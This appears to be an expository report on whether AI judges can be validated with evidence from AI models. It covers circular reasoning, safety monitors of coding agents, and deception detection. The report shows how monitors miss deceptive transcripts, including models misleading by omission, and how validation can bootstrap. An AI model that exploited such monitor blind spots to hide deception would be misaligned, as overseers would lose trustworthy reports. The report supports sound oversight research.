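# Circular reasoning in validating AI judges with AI-derived evidence

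## What AI judges do and how AI-derived evidence enters their validation

An AI judge is a language model that people use to grade, compare, label or monitor the outputs of a model, called the target model. (A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it.) AI judges now do much of the reading that people used to do, so it matters how often their verdicts are correct. Much of the evidence about their accuracy also comes from AI models, sometimes from the judge itself. Philosophers have long disputed arguments of this kind, such as relying on memory to show that memory is accurate.

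### How a judge works

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write an AI judge as a function:

R = P_θ(X_n, C)

Here X_n stands for the n outputs being judged, and C is the context, which contains the instructions, the criteria and perhaps some worked examples. P_θ is the language model with trained parameters θ, and R is the verdict. The judge scores or labels a single output when n is 1, picks the better of two when n is 2, and can rank the outputs when n is larger.

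Many judges are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt. A prompt for detecting harmful content might describe the task, define harmful content, and ask for the word "harmful" or "not_harmful" and an explanation. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, count each pairing of a model with a prompt as a separate judge. This is sensible because evidence about one pairing may reveal little about another. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared judges built on ten models. They measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it passed a wrong answer, and found that changing the model could shift it by as much as 56.1 percentage points.

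Developers can also train a model specifically to judge by adjusting θ on examples of verdicts, but it is unclear how much this helps. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open-source models. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, the trained detectors barely beat prompted ones, and larger prompted models often did better than the trained detectors.

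### What people use judges for

The most familiar use of AI judges is grading answers in research. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation published from 2020 to 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used AI judges. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of that year's papers explicitly checked the judge against human judgments.

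AI judges are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training strengthens whatever led to high rewards. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and assign the reward. No such program exists for medical advice, so developers have an AI judge score each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same rubrics under five different judges. Its scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before this training. In this role, a judge's mistakes misdescribe the target model and are also trained into it.

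Judges also check for deceptive or unsafe behaviour, in both real and simulated sessions. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. A GPT-5.4 model reviews each session after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one model probed the target model. Claude Mythos 5, the target's immediate predecessor, then scored the target's conduct on several dozen dimensions.

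### Reference labels, agreement and accuracy

Validating a judge means gathering evidence about how often its verdicts are correct on the task people will use it for. Researchers usually collect test items, obtain a reference label for each one (the answer that will count as correct), run the judge on the items, and compare its verdicts with the labels. This comparison directly measures agreement, the rate at which verdicts match labels. Researchers commonly report agreement as accuracy, the rate at which verdicts are true. This is harmless as long as the labels are right.

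Labels usually come from human judgment, and there is often little of it. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, four legal experts reviewed 50 randomly chosen cases. On one question, their agreement with the AI judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.452. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. It equals (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Biskupski and Kleber had one person label 534 items.

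People disagree with each other too. For each sentence, Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid 15 raters to score toxicity and 10 to score sentiment. Agreement was 0.86 for sentiment and only 0.68 for toxicity, where 1 is full agreement. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human labels take on the biases and inconsistencies of those labels.

The arguments in this report use one example judge, J, which reads 1,000 transcripts of a target model at work and flags those it classifies as deceptive. Of the 1,000 transcripts, 100 are actually deceptive.

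| | J flags | J passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

J classifies 60 + 855 = 915 transcripts correctly, an accuracy of 91.5%. A judge that always answers "honest" would score 90% without detecting any deception. Kappa separates the two judges better, at about 0.54 for J and 0 for the constant judge. But J still misses 40% of the deceptive transcripts, and only 60 of its 105 flags (57%) are correct.

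The last figure also depends on how common deception is. If one transcript in a thousand were deceptive and J's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 1% of its flags would be correct. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes a real case of this, in which AI judges monitor messages for MagicSchool, whose AI tools millions of teachers use. Real failures were so rare that at first 0.6% of flags were correct. A redesign, which included flagging a message only when repeated runs of the judge all failed it, raised this to 49%.

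### Why people turn to AI for labels

All the numbers for J assume that somebody knows which 100 transcripts are deceptive. Finding out takes a lot of work. Vaugrante and Hagendorff needed 15,000 individual ratings for 1,200 test items, each a single sentence, whereas an agent's transcript can run to hundreds of steps.

Volume also limits human review. Experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts in Anthropic's assessment. Biskupski and Kleber call human evaluation the gold standard but set it aside as too slow and costly for the number of tests that new models require.

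The third difficulty is that some outputs are hard for anyone to label, even with unlimited money. EleutherAI, a research group that ran an exercise in detecting deception, found that current definitions of deception work best when a model makes a definite claim that can be compared with one of its established beliefs. In long tasks, a model may mislead by leaving things out, without writing any single false sentence, and such cases are harder both to label and to detect. Human labels therefore tend to be least reliable on the transcripts where a check on J would be most useful, and a capable model that has read the whole transcript starts to look like the better labeller.

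### The routes by which AI-derived evidence enters

AI-derived evidence consists of test items, labels, analyses or code that the judge or a related model produced or shaped. A related model might be an earlier version of the judge, a model from the same developer, or one trained on much the same data. Evidence about a judge is outside evidence if its correctness does not depend on the judge or related models being reliable. AI-derived evidence can enter a validation by at least six routes, and one validation may involve several.

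1. The judge scores its own verdicts. Researchers may take its verdicts as the reference labels, or show the judge its first verdict and ask it to find mistakes. Biskupski and Kleber tried the latter with six models, and nearly every combination of model and prompt did worse after the review than before.

2. A related model supplies the reference labels. The validation then measures how well two models match. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* has a neighbouring arrangement: in that study Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol, from a different developer, argued against every severe flag and could overturn it, and people reviewed the disagreements.

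3. A model writes or filters the test items. Grok 4.1 wrote all the sentences that Vaugrante and Hagendorff's raters scored. The labels there are human, but the sample contains only the sorts of toxic sentence that Grok 4.1 produces. Filtering can do more damage. If a model discards the items it finds confusing, a related judge will face an easier test than the world will set it.

4. Developers train the judge on its own verdicts. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes two such methods: Self-Taught Evaluators, which learn from artificial comparisons without human data, and Meta-Rewarding, in which a model critiques its own evaluations. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) applies the idea to judges of text and images. The improvement on safety tests was modest, and the paper attributes this to the absence of harmful content from the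 self-generated training data.

5. A model writes or debugs the evaluation code. This code extracts each verdict, matches it to a label and does the counting. A small slip can matter: if the code records every unreadable verdict as "honest", it will be right nine times in ten on J's transcripts, and J will get the credit.

6. Human raters use AI help. A rater with a long transcript may ask a model for a summary. Should the summary leave out the passage that the judge also missed, the rater's label will repeat the omission while looking like independent human evidence.

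The six routes on this list concern where the evidence about a judge comes from. Anthropic's use of Mythos 5 to judge Mythos 5.1 is not included because there the judge is related to the model it evaluates, which is a separate issue. The two issues often occur together, but a judge can be related to its target model without being validated on AI-derived evidence, and vice versa.

Real studies combine these routes. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's other task, judges assessed whether answers to 600 very hard exam questions were correct. The researchers ran 60 judge designs and used any verdict shared by at least 90% of them as the reference label. This settled 553 of the labels, and people resolved the other 47. All 60 designs agreed on 429 items, so every judge automatically scored full marks on those, and at least 90% of the designs agreed on another 124. With those votes, average accuracy could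 not have fallen below about 90%, even if all 553 labels had been false. The reported average was 96.5%. The judges had the verified answer to each question, so most of the labels are probably true, but the same votes would have produced the same agreement score without those answers.

Researchers also often combine AI-derived evidence with human checking. Yang and colleagues, whose survey found few papers that validated their AI judges, used language models to read the papers and then had people annotate samples. In a sample of 90 papers, the human annotations matched the model's answer on whether the paper had compared its judge with human evaluation in 88.9% of cases.

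In the purest case of the first route, Judge J itself supplies the reference labels for the 1,000 transcripts. The 40 deceptive transcripts that J passed are then labelled "honest", which matches J's verdicts, so they count as successes, as do the 45 false alarms. J scores 100%, and would do so even if it had caught none of the deceptive transcripts. Taking the labels from a second run of J would change the score only slightly. When Biskupski and Kleber ran each of their better judges five times on the same items, the runs agreed at least 95.54% of the time. They call this stability "reliability", a common usage, but a judge can make the same mistake on every run.

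### What the arguments have to settle

Here, a source is reliable if its reports on the kind of question at issue are mostly true. A source's reliability doesn't depend on whether anyone has checked it. A track record is a list of past cases showing what the source reported and what was true. People use track records to learn how reliable a source is, as an employer might review a weather forecaster's last hundred forecasts.

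A person is justified in believing that J is reliable when they have good enough grounds for the belief. They can be justified even if J is unreliable, because a careful investigator may have excellent grounds and still be wrong. Someone who guesses correctly that J is reliable, without any grounds, has a true belief but no justification for it.

A track record for J compares its verdicts with the facts. When outside evidence establishes those facts, we can infer J's reliability from the record in the ordinary way. When J or related models supply some or all of the answers used for comparison, the record is only as good as the sources it was supposed to test. One response is that such a record is worthless. Another is that people can check their own memory and eyesight only by using memory and eyesight, yet they seem to know a fair amount about both. The question is whether a track record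 that rests on AI-derived evidence can ever justify believing that the judge is reliable and, if so, what distinguishes those cases from J marking its own work.

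## Four kinds of circular argument, and whether all AI judging of AI is circular

Judge J marking its own work is plainly circular, but people use the word for four different faults. An argument may include its conclusion among its premises, or it may rely on the rule whose reliability is in question. The other two kinds, bootstrapping and self-verification, take their premises from the source whose reliability is in question, and philosophers call them epistemically circular.

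### Circular premises and circular rules

A premise-circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises. If someone says that Anna can be trusted because she never misleads anyone, and that she never misleads anyone because she can be trusted, they have given you no reason to trust her. A developer would argue in the same way by citing J's agreement with a set of labels as proof that J is accurate, and then defending the labels by saying that J produced them and J is accurate.

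Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls this "logical circularity" and points out that it does not make an argument invalid. The argument "p, therefore p" is obviously valid, but anyone entitled to assert the premise was already entitled to the conclusion. Fulmer (2024), in *Is Validity Circular?*, takes up an old worry that the definition of validity makes every valid argument circular, and finds it difficult to define premise circularity in a way that avoids this. The difficulty matters little here, since few people would state "J is accurate" as a premise in an argument that J is accurate.

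A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to reach the conclusion that the same rule is reliable. The standard example, set out in *The Problem of Induction* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns a rule R for generalising from experience: having observed that most Fs are Gs, infer that most Fs are Gs. The argument is:

So far, rule R has usually led to true conclusions.
Therefore, rule R usually leads to true conclusions.

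People argue like this in everyday life when they say that learning from experience has always worked, so it will go on working. The premise is only about past successes, and it could be true even if the conclusion were false. The argument is circular because the step from premise to conclusion uses R. Some philosophers, including Richard Braithwaite and Max Black, have defended this argument as a justification of induction.

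For an AI version, suppose a laboratory settles disputed labels with a rule of accepting the majority answer from a panel of five models. Someone asks the panel whether its majority answers are usually right, and four of the five models output yes. The laboratory applies its rule and concludes that they are. Anyone can confirm the premise that four models answered yes by reading the outputs, so only the inference from that premise to the conclusion depends on the rule.

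### Alston's account of epistemic circularity

Suppose you form the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Alston could check by looking for himself, but then he would be using eyesight to check eyesight. If he did this for a large sample of beliefs, he could build a track record:

At time t₁, S₁ formed the perceptual belief that p₁, and p₁ is true.
At time t₂, S₂ formed the perceptual belief that p₂, and p₂ is true.
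(And so on.)
Therefore, sense experience is a reliable source of belief.

The conclusion appears nowhere among the premises, but a person has to look to find out that p₁ is true. On Alston's account, the argument is epistemically circular because a person must rely on the conclusion to consider themselves justified in believing the premises. They rely on it in practice by trusting their senses, though they may never have put it into words. If a critic kept asking why anyone should believe the premises, the answer would eventually have to be that the senses are reliable. Someone who seriously doubted their reliability could not rationally accept the argument, because they would doubt its premises too.

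Alston adds that this reliance comes from the situation of human beings, not from the argument's logical form or the meaning of its sentences. Humans can't learn about goldfinches without using their senses at some point. Creatures with another way of learning about them could give the same argument, word for word, without circularity.

The same is true of a track record for J:

J flagged transcript 1, and it was deceptive. J passed transcript 2, and it was honest, and so on. Therefore, J is reliable.

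The results are ordinary evidence if investigators identified deception by comparing each transcript with logs of what the target model did, but the argument is epistemically circular if they relied on J's verdicts. Both methods could produce the same results table, so a reader has to know where the labels came from.

Asking someone else may not avoid the circularity. Alston remarks that getting a second person to look for the goldfinch "hardly changes the logic of the situation", because that person uses sense perception too. A camera only postpones the problem, since somebody must look at the photograph. Taking labels from a model closely related to J may be similar, depending on what counts as the same source. Alston notes that one can describe a source narrowly, as the habit of forming beliefs about nearby trees from how they look, or widely, as the habit of forming beliefs about one's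 surroundings from sense experience. J might likewise be described as one model with one prompt, a member of a developer's model family, or a language model, and the wider the description, the more validations count as circular.

Circular evidence is also harder to excuse for J than for sense perception. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are basic, and he argues that a circular track record can, under some conditions, still justify trust in them. J isn't basic, because people can read its transcripts and inspect the logs, even if doing so is slow and expensive.

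### Bootstrapping and self-verification

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, distinguishes two ways of using a source as evidence of its own reliability. One is bootstrapping, in which a person trusts the source's reports one by one, counts each as a success, and infers that the source is reliable. For example, a driver might believe every reading of her fuel gauge, count each reading as correct, and conclude that the gauge is reliable. Using J's verdicts on the 1,000 transcripts as the reference labels is bootstrapping.

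Self-verification is more direct. In Barnett's example, Raymond visits an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights always answer yes-or-no questions correctly, knaves always answer them incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond meets an islander without knowing which kind he is and asks, "Are you a knight?" The islander says yes, and Raymond believes him. Similarly, the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. *Epistemic Circularity*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces the subject with Reid's example.

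The islander's answer does carry some information. Suppose the three sorts are equally likely at the start. A knight would certainly say yes. So would a knave, because the correct answer is no, and a fool would say yes half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the islander is a knight is then:

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/5

This is a little above the original 1/3, but the probability of a knave has also risen to 2/5, while that of a fool has fallen to 1/5. As Barnett shows for a case with these odds, the source's expected reliability (the average of its possible accuracies, weighted by their probabilities) is still 1/2. Raymond therefore has more reason to think that the source's accuracy is extreme, but this doesn't give him more reason to trust it.

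An investigator would repeat Raymond's mistake by asking J whether its verdicts on deception are usually correct and believing it if it says yes. But J could say no, and Barnett stresses that this possibility distinguishes self-verification from bootstrapping, which is bound to produce a favourable result whatever the source reports.

### Faults that are not circular, and the routes sorted

A validation can be bad without being circular. One way to tell is to imagine replacing every label with one established by outside evidence, and ask whether the fault would remain. For example, if the test items and their labels leaked into J's training data, J could score well by recalling the answers. Better labels wouldn't help, because the score is accurate for those items and the error is to infer that J will do as well on new ones. If J is simply inaccurate, outside labels would reveal that it misses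 40 of the 100 deceptive transcripts, but it would still miss them. A circular validation, however, stops being circular as soon as the labels come from outside, and its result may turn out to have been right.

The table classifies the six routes by which AI-derived evidence enters a validation. None is premise-circular as it stands, and an argument is rule-circular only when someone defends a procedure, such as majority voting among models, by applying it. In most of the remaining cases, the classification depends on what the investigator takes on trust. The first route has two rows because J may either supply the labels or review its own verdicts.

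| Route | What the investigator takes on trust | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| J's verdicts serve as the labels | Each verdict | Bootstrapping |
| J reviews its own verdicts | J's word that a verdict is right | Self-verification, one verdict at a time |
| A related model supplies the labels | The relative's verdicts | Bootstrapping at one remove, to the extent that the two models share errors |
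| A model writes or filters the items, and people label them | That the items resemble the real task | Epistemically circular only if J or a relative vouches for the resemblance |
| Developers train J on its own verdicts | Nothing yet | No argument until someone cites the training as evidence of accuracy |
| A model writes the evaluation code | That the code counts correctly | Epistemically circular if J or a relative wrote it and nobody else checked it |
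| Raters use AI summaries | That the summary omits nothing important | Hidden bootstrapping if J or a relative wrote the summary |

In the table, circularity depends on where a particular piece of evidence came from. On this view, validating J with outside labels isn't circular, and J's verdicts can then count as evidence about the target model.

### The claim that AI judging is circular by construction

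Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) reject that view in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. They hold that when one language model judges another, the justification is circular by construction, and that neither using a better model nor calibrating the judge can fix this.

Romanchuk and Bondar describe a problem in agents that call on tools, such as databases or other models. In one example, an analyst agent outputs the claim that a certain task should have priority, and a validator agent labels the analysis correct. The system records that label as evidence and marks the claim "validated" without checking anything new. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering. A system treats a weakly supported claim as well supported because it passed through a trusted interface. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model produces false content, because the laundered claim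 may well be true.

Their argument starts from a definition of warrant, the support that a proposition has:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

O is the set of observations behind P, and I is the set of inference rules that lead from O to P. A step increases warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new "validated" rule, defined as one whose correctness is externally established. Tools fall into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform observations in a fixed way. Generators, which include all language models, produce propositions that should not count as observations.

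The theorem, which they call Inevitable Self-Licensing, makes three assumptions about an agent system:

1. The agent's outputs and its tools' outputs belong to one type of proposition, P, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
2. The system accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever class of tool produced it.
3. The system gives each proposition a standing (it may assert it, assert it conditionally, or decline to answer), and propositions from language models can influence that standing.

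The proof sketch has six steps:

1. The agent's model, LLM₁, generates a proposition p₁.
2. A tool passes p₁ to a second model, LLM₂, which returns p₂.
3. By assumption 2, the system accepts p₂ as an observation.
4. By assumption 3, the system uses p₂ in deciding the standing of p₁.
5. Since p₂ belongs to P, a proposition of the same type as p₁ determines the standing of p₁.
6. Therefore an element of P "produced by the same epistemic process as p₁ itself" influences the standing of p₁, which is circular.

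They draw the corollaries that using a language model as a judge is structurally unsound whenever the judge and its target share a proposition space that does not mark which propositions are observations, and that replacing LLM₂ with a stronger model does not fix the problem.

### Same type of proposition, same source of error

The proof has a gap between step 5, that p₁ and p₂ are propositions of the same type, and step 6, that the same process produced them. None of the assumptions justifies this inference. Two witnesses' statements are also propositions of the same type, but we don't conclude that the second witness can never corroborate the first.

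The gap matters because p₁ and p₂ need not be about reliability. The target model might output a claim that it finished a task honestly, and J might classify the claim as true. This is not an argument for J's reliability, so it fits none of the four kinds of circular argument unless the two models count as a single source. Step 6 assumes without justification that they do.

The three assumptions do not determine whether a judge's verdict supports the claim it endorses, as J's figures show. Suppose the target model reports after each of the 1,000 sessions that it behaved honestly, which is true of 900. J passes 895 sessions, of which 855 were honest, so a pass from J raises the probability of honesty from 90% to 95.5%. A flag lowers it to 43%. A judge that simply repeats the target model's report would pass all 1,000 sessions, and its pass would leave the probability at 90%. Both judges are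 language models and could sit in a system that satisfies all three assumptions, but only J's verdicts carry information. Whether a verdict supports the claim depends on whether the judge tends to make errors on the same items as the target model.

Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that their notion of warrant is not a probability. A proposition has stronger warrant only if more observations or validated rules support it, and a bare verdict from J adds neither. This reply would have force if nobody had tested J. But if investigators have compared J's verdicts on the 1,000 transcripts with outside evidence, they can state the rule that when J flags a transcript drawn from the same population, the probability that it is deceptive is 57%. The comparison has externally established that this rule is correct, subject to sampling uncertainty. J's flag on transcript 1,001 is also an event that anyone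 can observe, like a thermometer reading. Together, the rule and the flag support a conclusion about the transcript by a step that meets Romanchuk and Bondar's own definition.

Their examples of validated rules are mathematical derivations, verified algorithms and domain axioms, which they contrast with "stochastic generation", meaning output that depends partly on chance. The 57% rule is a statistic that people worked out from checked cases, not something J generated. If they mean to exclude any rule about a process that involves chance, they must also exclude rules for reading a noisy sensor, yet they count sensors as observers. The 57% rule would fail if deception became much rarer or the transcripts changed in kind, but those are sampling problems, not circularity.

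Their claim about calibration fails for a similar reason. They argue that better generation adds no warrant "if the observation set *O* has not changed". They are right about adjusting J until its confidence matches its own verdicts or those of a closely related model, since that leaves *O* unchanged. But adjusting J against outside labels adds observations, so the condition no longer holds.

### Whether the argument condemns peer review

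All six steps of the proof work as well for peer review as they do for AI models, with people in place of the models and a journal in place of the agent system. A referee reads a manuscript and reports that its analysis is correct. People wrote the propositions in both the manuscript and the report. The journal treats the report as evidence and changes the manuscript's standing to "accepted".

One response is to accept the result. The *SLRV Framework*, a specification built on Romanchuk and Bondar's work, applies semantic laundering equally to human expert opinions, articles and reports, and admits them only as hypotheses or context. This position is consistent, but it demotes most of what anyone knows, since people learn most things from other people. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* (2013) similarly argues that if epistemic circularity is always vicious, nobody can give a cogent argument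 for the reliability of anything, even a car.

Another response is that good reviewers make new observations, so the theorem need not rule out their reviews. In a companion paper on software review, *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), Romanchuk and Bondar write that when the volume of work is low, human reviewers inspect the code and run tests to establish for themselves that a change is justified. When the volume is too high, they write, reviewers start approving changes because the automated checks have passed, and the approval no longer reflects any understanding of the change.

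This distinction is sensible, but it does not separate people from models. A hurried person who approves a change because a status light is green adds no evidence, while a model that runs the tests does, because the result comes from the test program. Similarly, J reads the whole transcript, which contains much more than the target model's one-line assurance of honesty. Both J and a human reviewer may misread the transcript, and we find out how often each does by checking.

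### The best reply for Romanchuk and Bondar

The theorem is much stronger if we read it as a claim about record-keeping. Romanchuk and Bondar say that it does not cover every architecture, and that a system can prevent laundering by marking the outputs of generators and keeping them out of its observations. In a system that records every tool result as an observation, J's verdict would have the same standing as a database record whether or not anybody had tested J. A more accurate judge would give true verdicts more often, but their standing would still not reflect any check, so a better model does not fix this problem. The problem also seems common, since few papers in the survey by Yang and colleagues had checked their AI judges against people.

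The remedy in Romanchuk (2026), *Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts*, fits this reading. The draft repeats that using another model to judge model outputs is circular, but its rules are more moderate. A system must mark tool outputs that contain model-written text as "inferred", never as "observed", and weak grounds still permit a conditional statement but not a flat assertion. A system also may not use an agent's own content as grounds for that agent's claims. This last rule depends on a proposition's source, whereas the theorem depends only on its type, so the rule would block bootstrapping without forbidding every verdict by one model on another.

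Adding a fourth assumption, that LLM₁ and LLM₂ make the same mistakes, would repair the proof. Step 6 would then be close to the truth, because the second model would approve the first model's errors along with its correct answers. The assumption is plausible, since models have so much training data in common. But people can measure how often two models err together, and the rate may differ between pairs. A judge that shared fewer of the target model's errors would then make the argument less circular, which Romanchuk and Bondar say a change of model can never do.

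## Using induction to justify induction

Anyone who checks Judge J on 1,000 transcripts and then relies on it for transcript 1,001 is drawing a conclusion about something they have not observed. Wesley Salmon's *The Problem of Induction* gives a simpler example, in which someone draws balls from an urn, finds that all the black ones taste of licorice, and concludes that the black balls still in the urn do too. The observations do not guarantee this, because somebody may have dropped a tasteless black marble into the urn. An inference is inductive if its premises support its conclusion without guaranteeing it, and most beliefs about the future rest on such inferences.

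In 1739 the philosopher David Hume asked what could justify inductive inferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, these inferences presuppose that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish this, since we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from observed cases to unobserved ones already presupposes the resemblance. Hume thought that people expect flames to be hot out of habit and that no argument supports the expectation, but he did not advise them to give it up.

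Several twentieth-century philosophers replied that experience can support induction, even though the argument is rule-circular. If they are right, a laboratory might defend a judge's rubric in the same way, by applying the rubric to itself.

### The argument and its premises

Max Black gave the argument from induction's past success a precise form in 1958. His version predicts only the next case, and its rule is roughly:

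From "most As examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B", infer that the next A will probably be B.

The argument for this next-case rule is:

Most examined uses of the rule on true premises, in a wide variety of conditions, have produced true conclusions. So the next use of the rule on true premises will probably produce a true conclusion.

Here the As are past uses of the rule, and B is success. People can check the premise by comparing old predictions with what happened.

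David Papineau, in *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, sets out the inductive argument for induction case by case. One person concluded from N observations that all As are Bs, and the conclusion was true. Another person concluded that all Cs are Ds, and that was true too, and so on. Therefore, whenever someone makes an induction, the conclusion is true.

Papineau admits that these premises have problems. Many past inductions failed, including that of Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expected its feed every day. Papineau concludes that simple generalisation is unreliable and that a defence should concern the more restricted methods scientists use. Also, people have observed only that As have been Bs so far, so nobody has seen that a conclusion about all As is true. Black's version avoids this second problem because it concerns single predictions, which people can see come true.

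### Using a rule without assuming it

Richard Braithwaite responded in 1953 to the objection that this argument takes induction for granted. He argued that its premises include no statement about the inductive rule's reliability. A person who makes the argument uses the rule, which is different from assuming that the rule is reliable.

A dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 shows why this difference matters. Achilles offers the Tortoise two premises:

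(A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other. (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the conclusion Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not Z, so Achilles adds a premise C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. This can go on forever. According to Lander University's commentary on the dialogue, a rule of inference cannot serve as one of an argument's premises. At some point a reasoner has to use a rule, in good arguments as well as circular ones.

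Braithwaite also considered what makes a conclusion reasonable. One of his criteria, described in *Is Epistemic Circularity Vicious?*, requires only that the person reasonably believes the premise and that the rule is in fact effective. The person need not know that the rule is effective, or even have considered whether it is. James Van Cleve defended a similar position in 1984, drawing on reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can justify a belief whether or not the believer knows the process is reliable.

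Peter Achinstein objected in 1962 that Black's argument was still circular. Black replied, and Achinstein continued the dispute in *Circularity and Induction* (1963). Black counted an argument as circular if its conclusion was among its premises, or if nobody could come to know one of the premises without also coming to know the conclusion. His argument has neither fault, since people can learn how past predictions turned out without learning how the next one will. Achinstein objected to the step from premise to conclusion. Anyone who takes the past successes to support the conclusion is already assuming that the rule will work in a new case, which is what the conclusion states.

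Black is right that people can use a rule before forming any opinion about it. Children learn from experience long before they wonder whether learning from experience works. But Achinstein's objection is much stronger when someone has begun to wonder, because that person can accept the step only by setting aside the doubt that made them want an argument.

Papineau agrees that the argument can't persuade people who avoid induction. He intends it for people who already make inductions, have found no reason to distrust them, and want to know whether they are reliable. He adds that the standard proofs that deductive logic is reliable use deductive logic, so a general ban on rule circularity would disqualify deduction too. Cíntora Gómez (2005), in *¿Es legítima la justificación regla-circular de la inducción?*, replies that a sceptic would welcome this result, since the sceptic's point is that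 our most basic methods may have no justification. He thinks Papineau's argument only reaffirms what believers in induction already believe.

### Counter-induction and the crystal ball

Salmon's objection is that bad rules can support themselves in the same way. Consider a counter-inductive rule: if most As have been B, infer that the next A will not be B. Suppose that people have faced 100 yes-or-no questions, and that the next-case rule gave the right answer to 80 of them. Counter-induction, which always gives the opposite answer, was right about the other 20. Its supporters can now argue:

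Counter-induction has usually led to false conclusions.
Therefore, the next use of counter-induction will probably lead to a true conclusion.

The premise is true, and the step follows the counter-inductive rule. The same 100 results therefore support two rules that give opposite answers to question 101. If counter-induction gets that question wrong too, its supporters can count the failure as further evidence for it.

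Deductive fallacies can also be used to support themselves. Affirming the consequent is the mistake of inferring P from "if P, then Q" and Q. Salmon constructs this argument: if affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black; coal is black; therefore, affirming the consequent is valid. Both premises are true (the first because coal is black whether or not the rule is valid), and the argument uses the same rule it is meant to justify.

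Salmon also imagines a crystal gazer who answers doubts about his method by looking into his crystal ball and announcing that crystal gazing will predict the future successfully. If a scientist objects that the method has a poor record, the gazer can answer that scientists use their own method to assess their method, so he may do the same, and that he sees in the crystal ball that science is about to have a run of bad luck.

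Black would reject these arguments because we have independent reasons to think the rules are bad. But if nobody had noticed those reasons, as Salmon imagines, the self-supporting arguments would look as good as the argument for induction, so something other than the form of the argument must distinguish the good rule from the bad ones. Black claimed only that a self-supporting argument can raise our confidence in a rule we already know to be fairly good, not that it answers Hume's general question. Raising our confidence even in such a rule requires new cases, because repeating the evidence that first led people to trust it adds nothing.

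Induction does differ from counter-induction in that it can succeed and support itself at the same time. Counter-induction supports itself only while it is failing, because if it started to succeed, its supporters would have to infer from the successes that it would fail next time. But this difference doesn't rule out crystal gazing, since a crystal gazer can keep seeing in the crystal that his method will succeed, whatever his record.

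### Which rules may support themselves

Van Cleve replies by appealing to the rule's actual reliability. If induction is reliable, the inductive argument can justify its conclusion. The counter-inductive argument has the same form, but it justifies nothing because counter-induction is unreliable.

This position is consistent, but it doesn't help someone choose between rules, because they would have to apply some rule to find out which one is reliable. *Is Epistemic Circularity Vicious?* concludes that Braithwaite, Black and Van Cleve shifted the burden of proof to their critics without giving a positive argument that such circularity is harmless.

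The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on induction defends an "innocent until proven guilty" presumption for rules that people already use. People may rely on such a rule, even in an argument for the rule itself, until they find a specific reason to doubt it. Counter-induction loses this presumption because it has usually failed. The reason for the presumption is that justification has to start somewhere, and people can start only from the beliefs and methods they already have.

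Paul Boghossian tries to specify which rules people may use "blindly", without a prior argument for them. Carroll's dialogue shows that there must be some such rules, or nobody could draw any conclusion. According to Cíntora Gómez's summary, Boghossian requires that the rule help to fix the meaning of an expression in the argument. Someone who accepts "P" and "if P, then Q" but sees no reason to accept Q probably doesn't mean by "if" what the rest of us do. In *Blind Reasoning* (2003), Boghossian also excludes rules that belong to defective concepts, since otherwise people could make any inference legitimate by inventing a word for it.

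This condition excludes crystal gazing and affirming the consequent, but it may also exclude induction. A person who expects the next black ball to taste of quinine is reasoning badly, but they don't seem to misunderstand "black", "ball", "next" or any other word. The condition better suits deductive logic, which was Boghossian's main concern.

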